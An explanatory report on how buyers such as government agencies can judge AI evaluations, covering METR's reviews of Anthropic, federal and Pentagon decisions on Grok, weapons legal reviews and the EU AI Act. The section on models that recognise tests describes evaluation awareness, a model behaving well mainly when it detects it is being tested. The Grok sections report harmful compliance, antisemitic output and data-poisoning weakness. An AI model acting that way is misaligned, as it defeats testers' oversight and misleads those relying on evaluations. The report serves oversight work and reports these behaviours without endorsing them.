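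A buyer who hears only that an outside reviewer agreed with the seller can miss most of what the reviewer found. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a claim in an Anthropic report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Buyers should therefore ask a reviewer both whether the claim is true and whether the seller's evidence supports it.

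These criticisms are also some evidence of METR's credibility. A reviewer's favourable findings are more credible if it has also publicly criticised the company that gives it access, especially if the company could have blocked the review. A veto may keep unfavourable reviews from being published, which makes a favourable one less informative. A buyer choosing among testers could ask each for a report in which it gave a client bad news.

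### More access, less to publish

On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. They would get office space and company computers, but not customer data, legally privileged information or, as a rule, details of the models' internal design. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It also gave up the right to block METR's publications, though it can still remove information in categories agreed beforehand and has the final say on what falls into them. METR can say publicly how much access it had.

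Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. At the lowest of its three levels, the company decides what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator can publish only what the company approves. A buyer reading a favourable review should find out which terms applied.

Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR could not do the job of a bank examiner. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic could take back any authority it has. METR's published criticisms partly address the concern about independence, and the October terms partly address publication. But METR still can't give Anthropic orders the way a regulator can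 give them to a bank. A large customer might have more influence, since it can refuse to renew a contract if the outside evaluators lose their access.

METR published two further assessments in November, after receiving far more non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

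Anthropic's reason is plausible, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and list what it couldn't discuss. But readers had to take more on trust, even though METR had seen more. This is a general problem with deep access, because companies often have the best reason to keep the most revealing evidence secret. Cotra would prefer companies to publish more of it so that many researchers can debate what it means. A government that buys from such a company may be able to learn more than the public by sending one or two cleared officials to read the full report.

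### Models that recognise a test

An advanced language model may behave better in a test than in real use, just as a learner driver may keep to the speed limit only during the driving test. The model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial situation or an unusually neat set of files. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. It can arise without a plan to deceive anyone. If developers reward good behaviour during training in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations.

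Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report was also about evaluation awareness. METR (2026) thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the company's misalignment checks.

Running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem of a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. The tester will see harm in only about 0.1% of tests. In 1,000 tests, the tester has a 37% chance of seeing no harm at all, whereas the chance would be almost zero if the model behaved as it does in real use. Running 100,000 tests would give a precise estimate, but it would still be ten times too low.

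Testers can make tests more like real work, for instance by using past requests instead of invented ones, and can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Neither method is certain to work. The buyer can also check a sample of the system's work after fielding it, when there is no test to recognise, and start with tasks where mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. Test recognition is hardly a problem with a simple face-matching program, which compares pictures the same way whoever supplies them. It is most serious for general-purpose models that can act on their own.

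## Grok in the US government

The General Services Administration (GSA) has its own testers for general-purpose models, so federal agencies do not have to rely only on outside reviewers who depend on a developer for access. GSA's testers have examined Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. GSA offered Grok to every federal agency while keeping it off its own testing platform, and the Pentagon agreed to use it on classified systems despite reported warnings from other officials. Parts of the government therefore had evaluations of Grok but acted on them very differently, and an agency without testers could see little of the findings.

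### How GSA tests a general-purpose model

GSA opened USAi, its shared platform for AI models, in August 2025 and made it free to all federal agencies. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, a model must go through three evaluations before GSA adds it. Testers check whether it produces harmful output such as hate speech, measure how well it answers questions, and "red-team" it, which means they attack it to see whether its safeguards hold.

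Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the testing method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The testers run each model without a system prompt, then with one, then with a "negative" one, which presumably pushes the model towards bad behaviour. A system prompt is the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything.

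Grok's history shows why the prompt matters. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network X, apparently after somebody had added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologised and blamed a change to its code. A test using the old prompt a week earlier could easily have missed the problem, but a test with a negative prompt might have revealed how small a change could trigger this behaviour.

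GSA's test results go to a safety board, which approves or rejects a whole "family" of models, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4. This saves work, since companies release new versions every few months, but it relies on related models behaving alike. Officials who manage USAi at other agencies can view the results and compare models on cost, speed, ease of use or bias. GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it also tests for misinformation.

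### The 42-cent contract

USAi opened without Grok. Grok had also dropped out of a planned government-wide deal, and two people told Wired they believed its antisemitic posts were the reason. GSA said in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

Grok soon returned to GSA's schedule, the catalogue of contracts from which agencies can order. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes emails published by Wired in which Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". About a week later, agencies could order Grok 3 and Grok 4 on GSA's online marketplace. The emails are good evidence that an order from above put Grok back in the catalogue, but they don't show what the testers thought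 of it.

On 25 September GSA (2025) announced that each agency could use Grok 4 and a newer model, Grok 4 Fast, until March 2027 for a total of 42 cents. The announcement promised "secure access" but gave no test results. In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an unnamed GSA official said the safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias, tried to reproduce the July failures and looked for their cause. GSA's data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. The official did not describe the guidelines or mention any test of Grok 4 Fast. GSA still left Grok off USAi, which Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributes to continuing safety tests.

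A price agreement like this one sets what an agency pays and how it orders. It isn't evidence that the model is safe, because a company can offer a low price either way. OpenAI and Anthropic were charging $1 per agency, and Google, Microsoft and Meta had similar deals. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) explains that technology companies use such prices to get agencies accustomed to a product before charging more. An agency that saw a 20% chance that Grok was unsafe for its purposes should have kept that estimate after seeing the price. A very low price can even reduce scrutiny, as happened in the American cities where free tools escaped formal review.

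### What the reviewers reportedly found

Much of what outsiders know about the government's reviews comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (27 February 2026). The article relies mostly on unnamed sources. The table also includes the favourable finding that FedScoop reported.

| Reviewer | Reported conclusion | Evidence for the report |
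|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI office, under President Biden | Declined to use Grok: training data hard to trace, weak safeguards, too little red-teaming by xAI | Unnamed people |
| National Security Agency (NSA), November 2024 | Grok had security concerns that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not | Unnamed people describing a classified review |
| GSA's safety team and data office, by September 2025 | Agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines | One unnamed GSA official |
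| GSA team studying AI, by February 2026 | Failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" | Quotation from an internal report |
| Pentagon's responsible-AI team, by February 2026 | Doubts about whether Grok met government ethics and standards | Unnamed people describing internal memos |

GSA's two findings could both be true, though they seem to conflict. "Unsafe compliance" means doing something harmful because a user asks for it, and "unguarded" probably means without a protective system prompt or filters. Suppose Grok complied with 40 out of 100 harmful requests on its own, but only 2 out of 100 with a good system prompt. GSA could then reasonably approve it with the prompt and warn against using it without one. Fast Company's *Agriculture Department plans to use Grok, despite growing concerns over the chatbot* (2026) may oversimplify when it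 refers to "failed safety reviews". An agency without experts is the most likely to set the model up badly, so it would need to know about both findings.

The NSA's review was old by the time the Pentagon signed its agreement. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so the NSA must have looked at an earlier version, and xAI may have fixed some of the problems since. The people who described the review did not say what the problems were. Still, the review's conclusion reportedly deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

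People who had reviewed Grok more recently told The Wall Street Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which somebody corrupts the data a model depends on. This could matter a great deal for intelligence work. In December 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had promised military users "real‑time global insights from the X platform" in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Anybody can post on X, including a foreign intelligence service that wants to mislead American analysts.

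Gruenbaum replied that GSA had evaluated xAI's models rigorously and followed its procedures, and that it was determined to "keep it on schedule", apparently meaning that Grok would stay in the catalogue. So GSA seems to have acted on its testers' concerns when it decided what to put on USAi, but not when it decided what agencies could buy. Separating the two decisions can make sense, since a catalogue serves buyers with different needs and some can do their own tests, but only if the other buyers know that GSA has concerns.

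GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, reportedly raised concerns with the White House. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then called xAI, which told her that it had a separate government platform and was working on safety fixes. This second-hand account contains xAI's fullest reply to the reviews. The company did not respond to The Wall Street Journal, Axios or Reuters.

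Grok's public version had meanwhile failed again. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites researchers' estimate that it produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, and xAI restricted the image tools to paying customers. In *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, J. B. Branch argues that federal rules do not allow agencies to treat an approval as permanent, and that agencies should have suspended Grok pending a full review. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns against federal use of Grok. He rejects the objection that all models have flaws, because other models' flaws do not excuse Grok's. An agency choosing between models does have to compare them, but Branch is right that it should reconsider an approval when new evidence appears. The images are better evidence of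 how carefully xAI tests a product before releasing it than of how well Grok drafts a memo.

### Why the Pentagon went ahead

The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, along with similar contracts for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 it also agreed to use Grok on classified systems, a defence official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The military uses its classified systems for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations.

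Claude was the only model on those systems at the time, and the Pentagon was in a dispute with its maker, Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Defence officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, so they had a strong reason to sign with xAI whatever the reviewers thought of Grok.

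The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for wanting such terms and more than one supplier. If it depends on a single company, that company could object to an operation or withdraw its product. But the terms determine what the military may do with a model, not how reliably the model does it, and a second supplier helps only if its model is good enough to replace the first. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told The Wall Street Journal that he did not think Grok and Claude were peers in all the capabilities that matter to the military. By May, the Pentagon had alternatives to Grok, as Reuters counted seven companies with models on the classified networks.

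The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has continued in the courts, with two rulings that did not address whether Grok is safe. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

Another argument in the Pentagon's favor is that the acceptable risk depends on the use. Officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, according to The Wall Street Journal. A model that refuses to plan ruthless attacks is poorly suited to that role, so the readiness to comply that worried GSA could be an advantage there, and a bad answer does little harm if everybody knows it is part of a game. This is a good argument for approving Grok for war games, but not for using it to help choose targets. A contract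 for all lawful uses does not make that distinction, though the Pentagon's internal rules may.

The Pentagon's public replies did not address the reviewers' findings. When The Wall Street Journal asked about them, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had stepped down two weeks earlier, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. Johnson only referred the newspaper to a farewell post in which he praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations".

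Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to request a copy of the agreement. She also asked how the department had dealt with the concerns of GSA, the NSA and its own responsible-AI chief, and whether it had carried out any test and evaluation of Grok. She wanted answers by 30 March, unclassified as far as practicable. By early December 2026 no reply appeared to be public, though the Pentagon may have answered privately.

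### The government version

On 31 August 2026 the Department of War added "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. More than 1.7 million people had used the portal by then. The department had aimed to add Grok in early 2026. It suggested uses such as market research and managing supplies, and the features it listed included customisable workspaces but not the feed from X.

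The launch supports xAI's statement that it has a separate product for government. Such a product could avoid many of the public version's failures through a stricter system prompt, better filters or the removal of the X feed. It also needs its own tests, because results for the public Grok may understate or overstate its safety. The department did not publish any such tests or say which Grok model the product uses.

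It did announce that the product had accreditation at Impact Level 5. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, explains that Impact Levels concern the security of cloud services that hold data, and that level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified information. The accreditation is valuable evidence that the department's data will be safe from theft. But a chatbot can run in a secure data centre and still invent a regulation or help a user do something dangerous. A defence official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed" so that it could "experiment, iterate, and deploy" faster than its adversaries. Experiments can uncover such failures if somebody checks the answers and records the errors.

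Public Citizen complains in *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* that the government has published no evaluation of Grok, which the group believes White House rules require. The government still seemed to have published none in December 2026. The Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but a company can sign such an agreement before anyone knows how its models will perform.

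### What a small agency could infer

The Election Assistance Commission, a small federal agency that helps states run elections, was trying out Grok in the spring of 2026 and told Reuters its evaluation was "ongoing". A similar agency with no testers could judge Grok only by what it saw from outside.

The agency would learn from GSA's catalogue that it could buy Grok legally and on what terms. It might reasonably assume that GSA had also checked the product. GSA had run tests, but the emails about the White House show that Grok did not have to pass them to be listed.

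USAi is more informative, because GSA tests models before adding them. Suppose that 20% of models are unsafe for the agency's purposes, and that 90% of the unsafe models and 40% of the safe ones are missing from USAi. The safe ones are missing because GSA has not finished testing them or the company has not applied. Then only 4% of the models on USAi are unsafe, compared with 36% of those missing from it. A model's presence would be quite reassuring. Its absence would be a reason to ask questions, but most of the missing models would still be safe. OpenAI's models, for example, were on USAi at its launch but not among those The Wall Street Journal found there in February 2026, and there is no sign that they had failed a safety test.

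GSA officials were told in early 2026 to put xAI's logo on USAi, although Grok was still unavailable there. An agency that saw the logo and looked no further could also have wrongly concluded that Grok was available. Because USAi shows agencies GSA's results for the models it offers, they probably could not see the results for Grok, which they needed more than the others.

Another department's support for an AI system can seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is, because a large department should have experts. In April 2026 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) said it was "proud" to sponsor Grok for FedRAMP High, a security authorisation for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports that xAI will have to meet more than 400 security controls and pass a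 third-party assessment, which could take a couple of years. USDA's sponsorship shows that it wants Grok to pass, but it only begins this process. Even the finished authorisation would mostly concern data security, as the Pentagon's Impact Level does.

In May the USDA Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had put adopting AI ahead of security and governance controls, and had not adequately assessed the risks of all its AI uses. The published summary of its findings does not mention Grok. Three USDA IT staff told Reuters that they were not aware of anyone at the department using Grok.

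Several approvals may be no better evidence than one. FedScoop reported that the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management were using Grok, and that an Energy Department laboratory was piloting it. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had tested Grok separately on work like the small agency's, but would add nothing if each had relied on GSA's catalogue. At least some of the uses were minor, such as drafting documents and social media posts, where an agency can accept more mistakes than in advice to election officials.

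Rejections are harder to find out about. The Department of Veterans Affairs turned down a product built on Grok in April because it did not meet the department's requirements, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. The department did not announce the decision, so another agency would have learned of it only from the press. Low use is easier to see, because the government publishes inventories of its AI uses. Of more than 400 uses for which civilian agencies named a supplier in 2025, three involved Grok, all limited tests or pilots, while 234 involved OpenAI's technology. Grok's low use may have more to do with quality and habit than safety. A Pentagon source told Reuters that engineers at the Pentagon's research agency preferred other models partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there".

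The small agency could learn more by asking the other buyers what they had tested. It could ask USDA for its risk assessment and GSA for its report on Grok, including the version and system prompt GSA tested. If GSA would not share the report, the agency could at least ask for the prompt and the safety team's guidelines, then use them to test Grok on a hundred questions its own staff had already answered.

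## Legal checks before use: weapons reviews and the EU AI Act

A small agency could easily have mistaken Grok's place in GSA's catalogue for a finding that Grok was safe. A buyer could even more easily make the same mistake about a legal approval, because it has the authority of law and may follow a real inspection. Two laws require a check on certain AI systems before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers weapons and requires the buying state to check them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers civilian systems that could seriously harm people and leaves most of the checking to the seller.

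### What Article 36 asks of a state that buys weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The duty covers weapons that a state buys as well as those it develops. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains how to carry out such a review. A weapon counts as new if the buyer has never owned it, even if other armies have used it for years.

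The reviewer first asks whether international law bans the weapon outright, as it bans poison and blinding lasers. If not, the reviewer applies general legal tests, such as whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a particular military target, whether they can limit its effects, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The reviewer has to consider the weapon's normal or expected use, but not every possible misuse.

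A state that buys a weapon abroad should get all the relevant data from the seller and then finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement. According to Lawand and colleagues, it cannot simply rely on the seller's opinion that the weapon is lawful, or on another state's evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the seller's claims about accuracy may turn out to be wrong, and that the buyer may plan to use the weapon in a way the seller never considered. The law also differs between countries. The United States has joined neither the protocol nor the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, so an American lawyer could correctly approve a mine that most other states are forbidden to own.

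Under this rule, a small state may use a larger state's test results if it draws its own conclusion from them. It would need to know the test conditions and whether it will use the weapon in similar ones.

Lawand and colleagues also recommend that reviewers have the power to order tests, and think it hard to justify buying a weapon without a favourable decision. A reviewer who could order tests and block purchases would have much more power than reviewers in some American cities, who could not stop a purchase.

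### The evidence a review of an AI weapon needs

The Red Cross guide lists the technical facts a reviewer should examine, including the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, its failure rates, the area the weapon affects, and whether its users can limit the effects in time and space. AI makes the first two harder to establish, because the accuracy of a weapon that recognises targets with a camera depends on the light, the weather and the background.

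Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that chooses its own targets. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Under Article 36, the reviewer must determine whether using the weapon would be prohibited in "some or all" circumstances. The reviewer can therefore approve the vehicle for the first set of conditions rather than reject it, and have the limits written into the rules that commanders follow. This requires separate error rates for each kind of terrain and weather, because a single average would hide the lower accuracy in bad conditions.

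Even with a separate rate for each environment, the reviewer needs to know where the buyer plans to use the system and who else will be there. Suppose a drone's software correctly flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a road near the front with 50 of each, it flags about 48 military trucks and one civilian truck. On a road near a town, with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones, it flags about 10 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so two-thirds of the trucks it flags are civilian. The software is equally accurate on both roads, but a commander could hardly justify letting it attack without human approval on the second.

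The weapon's behaviour outside the tested range is harder to judge. A system trained on incomplete or artificial data may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. An enemy may also deceive it. Buchan mentions the possibility of altering a school bus so that the software takes it for a military vehicle. A test will not reveal this weakness unless the testers try such tricks.

Buchan also worries about systems whose developers cannot explain how they work, because a good test record may then be "more luck than judgement". This seems too strong for conditions that the testers have covered thoroughly, since luck is unlikely to explain why a weapon makes very few mistakes in thousands of varied trials. But an explanation matters a great deal for conditions that nobody has tested. For example, developers who know that the software recognises tanks by their shape can predict trouble when snow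 covers the tanks, while developers who don't know this would have to test it in snow to find out.

Buchan thinks that when the evidence is missing, the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to constant human control, and refuse approval if these limits would not work. A buyer can apply this rule without its own testers. However, the limits give the buyer less use for its money, as when an army may use its drones only in clear weather.

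States also disagree about which software needs a review. Buchan argues that Article 36 covers Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel has used to suggest people and buildings in Gaza for attack, even though people make the final decisions. The United States, which reviews weapons as a matter of policy, limits its reviews to weapons and weapon systems. A tool like Maven, which also identifies possible targets for people to assess, might therefore escape review there.

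### When an update needs a new review

Lawand and colleagues call for a new review when a modification alters how a weapon functions, or when new evidence about its performance emerges. Buchan would require one only after a material change, such as altering software that defends a state's own computer networks so that it attacks an enemy's, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. Australia intends to go further by reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their service.

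Many updates fall between Buchan's two examples. Suppose an update raises the share of tanks that a drone recognises from 85% to 95%, but also raises the share of tractors it mistakes for tanks from 1% to 3%. The drone's stated function hasn't changed, and the seller can honestly call the update an improvement. But the danger to farmers has tripled, and nobody will know unless somebody repeats the tests.

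Governments have discussed this at a United Nations expert group in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) calls for a review of any change with a "significant impact" on how such a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A buyer that cannot measure the impact itself could write a contract that requires the seller to report both error rates before installing each update.

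### How many states conduct reviews

Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist that Buchan still cites in 2026. The true number may be higher. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, notes that states need not show their reviews to anyone, no international body checks compliance, and there are no established international standards for a review. Still, Buchan thinks many parties to the protocol probably do not meet their obligation.

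The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) has collected descriptions of how the United States, New Zealand and seven European countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, run their reviews. All nine are wealthy, which suggests that the states least able to test a weapon may also be the least likely to review one. Wealth does not guarantee expertise, though, since SIPRI also describes a general shortage of staff who understand AI in today's militaries.

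Most proposals for sharing concern how states conduct reviews. France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. Australia convened expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third meeting, where government experts presented their national practices. The Geneva group's 2025 draft also encourages a "voluntary exchange of relevant practices" that takes account of national security and commercial secrets.

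The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). A revised draft that the chair circulated shortly before still included legal reviews, and Armenia welcomed their inclusion, according to another transcript (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a binding treaty, had objected in March that the 2025 draft listed reviews as something states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", although Article 36 already requires them. The objection is right for parties to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not parties.

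A state that has never conducted a review could learn from these exchanges whom to appoint and what to ask, but not whether a particular drone confuses tractors with tanks. It would need another state's findings and test data for that, and states usually keep these secret. However, Lawand and colleagues reported in 2006 that most American reviews were unclassified and that the public could request them, and that Swedish reviews also fell under a law on public access. A government considering an American weapon could at least ask for the review and the tests behind it.

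### How the EU AI Act divides the checking

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly according to its purpose. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before its provider, usually the company that developed it, puts it on the EU market. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system.

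| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software that decides on public benefits, marks exams or screens job applicants | The provider itself |
| Software that identifies people from their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied official technical standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI that is a safety part of a product which already needs outside approval, such as a lift | Usually the body that approves the product |
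| Systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes | Nobody, because the Act excludes them |

The provider's own assessment is therefore enough for many of the systems that public bodies buy. MiDAS, Michigan's faulty system for detecting unemployment fraud, would probably have counted as high-risk in the EU because the Act covers systems used to reclaim benefits. But its provider could have approved it without any outside review.

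The outside body is called a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, can obtain the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as Evolv paid NCS4, but must declare that it has not made the same application to another one. This makes it harder to hire several testers and show only the best result. For face identification systems meant for the police or immigration authorities, a public regulator replaces the notified body, so the provider cannot choose its assessor.

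Some systems fall outside these checks. A provider can conclude that a product is not high-risk, even if its purpose is on the Act's list, because it does only a narrow procedural task, for example. The provider must document its reasons, and it cannot use this exception for software that profiles people. A weapons scanner at a school entrance is probably not on the list at all, so the Act would not have prevented Utica's mistake.

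### What the CE mark attests

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system or its documents. The mark indicates that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider takes legal responsibility for that statement. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer can see whether an outsider was involved. Without a number, the mark is a vendor claim. It is still more credible than an advertisement, because a provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

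The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for a system's purpose but sets no figure, so the CE mark does not guarantee any particular error rate. Two benefits systems with the mark could differ widely in how many claimants they assess wrongly.

The instructions for use are more informative. The provider must include the accuracy it has tested and users can expect, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. This is far more than American cities usually get from sellers' FactSheets, but the figures still come from the provider. The full technical documentation goes to regulators and any notified body but not to customers, so a buyer that wants it has to ask for it in the contract.

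### What a public body must still do

A public body that uses a high-risk system has duties of its own, which the provider's assessment does not discharge. For most uses, it must:

- confirm that the provider has entered the system in an EU database, and not use it otherwise;
- assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use;
- assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system;
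- follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider if it appears dangerous.

In the rights assessment, the body describes how it will use the system, which people it could harm and how, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. The body could do all this carefully without ever running the system. It may still find that nobody knows the error rate for, say, claimants with disabilities, and a good official would then ask for it before going ahead.

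A public body that buys a system for one purpose and uses it for another can become its provider under the law. If a town buys software to sort letters and then uses it to decide who gets housing assistance, the town has to do the conformity assessment, and it probably lacks the staff to do so.

If there is an imminent threat to life, police can start using a system that has not completed its assessment and ask for permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

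### The postponement and the military exclusion

Buyers cannot yet rely on most of this. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect in July 2026, days before many of the duties would have begun. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards were late. This is a fair reason, since without a standard, a provider that assesses its own system has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means. But a town that buys benefits software in December 2026 will have no CE mark under the Act to check. It could copy the Act's rules on instructions into its contract and require the seller to state error rates for each group of claimants.

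Systems already in use may have even longer to comply. Under the 2024 text, those intended for public authorities had until August 2030, unless their design changed significantly before then.

The EU AI Act's exclusion of military systems has no end date. It depends on how people use a system, so if police borrow an army's surveillance software to watch a demonstration, the Act can apply to that use. A loitering munition is an armed drone that flies over an area, finds or is given a target, and destroys itself in hitting it. For such a weapon, a defence ministry has only the Article 36 review, if its country conducts one.

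### Whether a legal approval can replace a test

Arguably, a buyer without evaluation capacity should rely on legal review, which at its best makes someone else do the testing that the buyer cannot. A reviewer with legal powers can order tests, block the purchase, and demand data that a seller would refuse to give an ordinary customer. The seller also risks a penalty for making false statements to the reviewer, which it does not risk by giving a flattering demonstration.

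But nobody can tell from the approval alone whether this happened. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 systems are unsafe. Suppose the reviewer approves all the safe ones. A reviewer who reads only the sellers' documents might catch the 4 unsafe systems whose faults are visible on paper, which lowers the chance that an approved system is unsafe from 20% to about 17%. A reviewer who orders suitable tests might catch 16, which lowers it to about 5%. Both reviewers could issue the same certificate, and neither Article 36 nor a provider's self-assessment under the AI Act guarantees a buyer a review that includes such tests.

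Even a thorough legal review may not show a buyer whether a weapon works well. Buchan notes that Article 36 does not require a technical review of how efficient a weapon is. A loitering munition that loses its radio link and crashes into an empty field on four flights out of ten could be lawful, since it endangers no civilians there, but soldiers who count on it to stop a tank may die. The Geneva group's 2025 draft lists legal reviews in one paragraph and, in a separate one, calls for testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, so that users understand what a weapon can and cannot do.

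A ministry that receives a legal approval should ask the reviewer what conditions are attached, which version of the software it covers, and who ran the tests. If only the seller tested the system, the approval is a legal opinion based on the seller's own claims.

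## The Pentagon's weapons testing office

The US armed forces can test weapons themselves because they have the ranges, targets, engineers and soldiers that most buyers lack. But the officials who run a weapons programme want it to succeed and may judge it too kindly. Since 1983 a separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has overseen the most realistic tests and reported on them to the defence secretary and Congress. The armed forces were buying more AI, which is harder to test than a rifle, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to cut most of its civilian posts.

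### From the maker's tests to the director's report

Congress created the office after two notorious purchases, the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that soldiers and marines died in Vietnam with jammed M16s, which the military had issued in a hurry without fixing known faults. The Sergeant York failed its tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross to Hegseth, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August.

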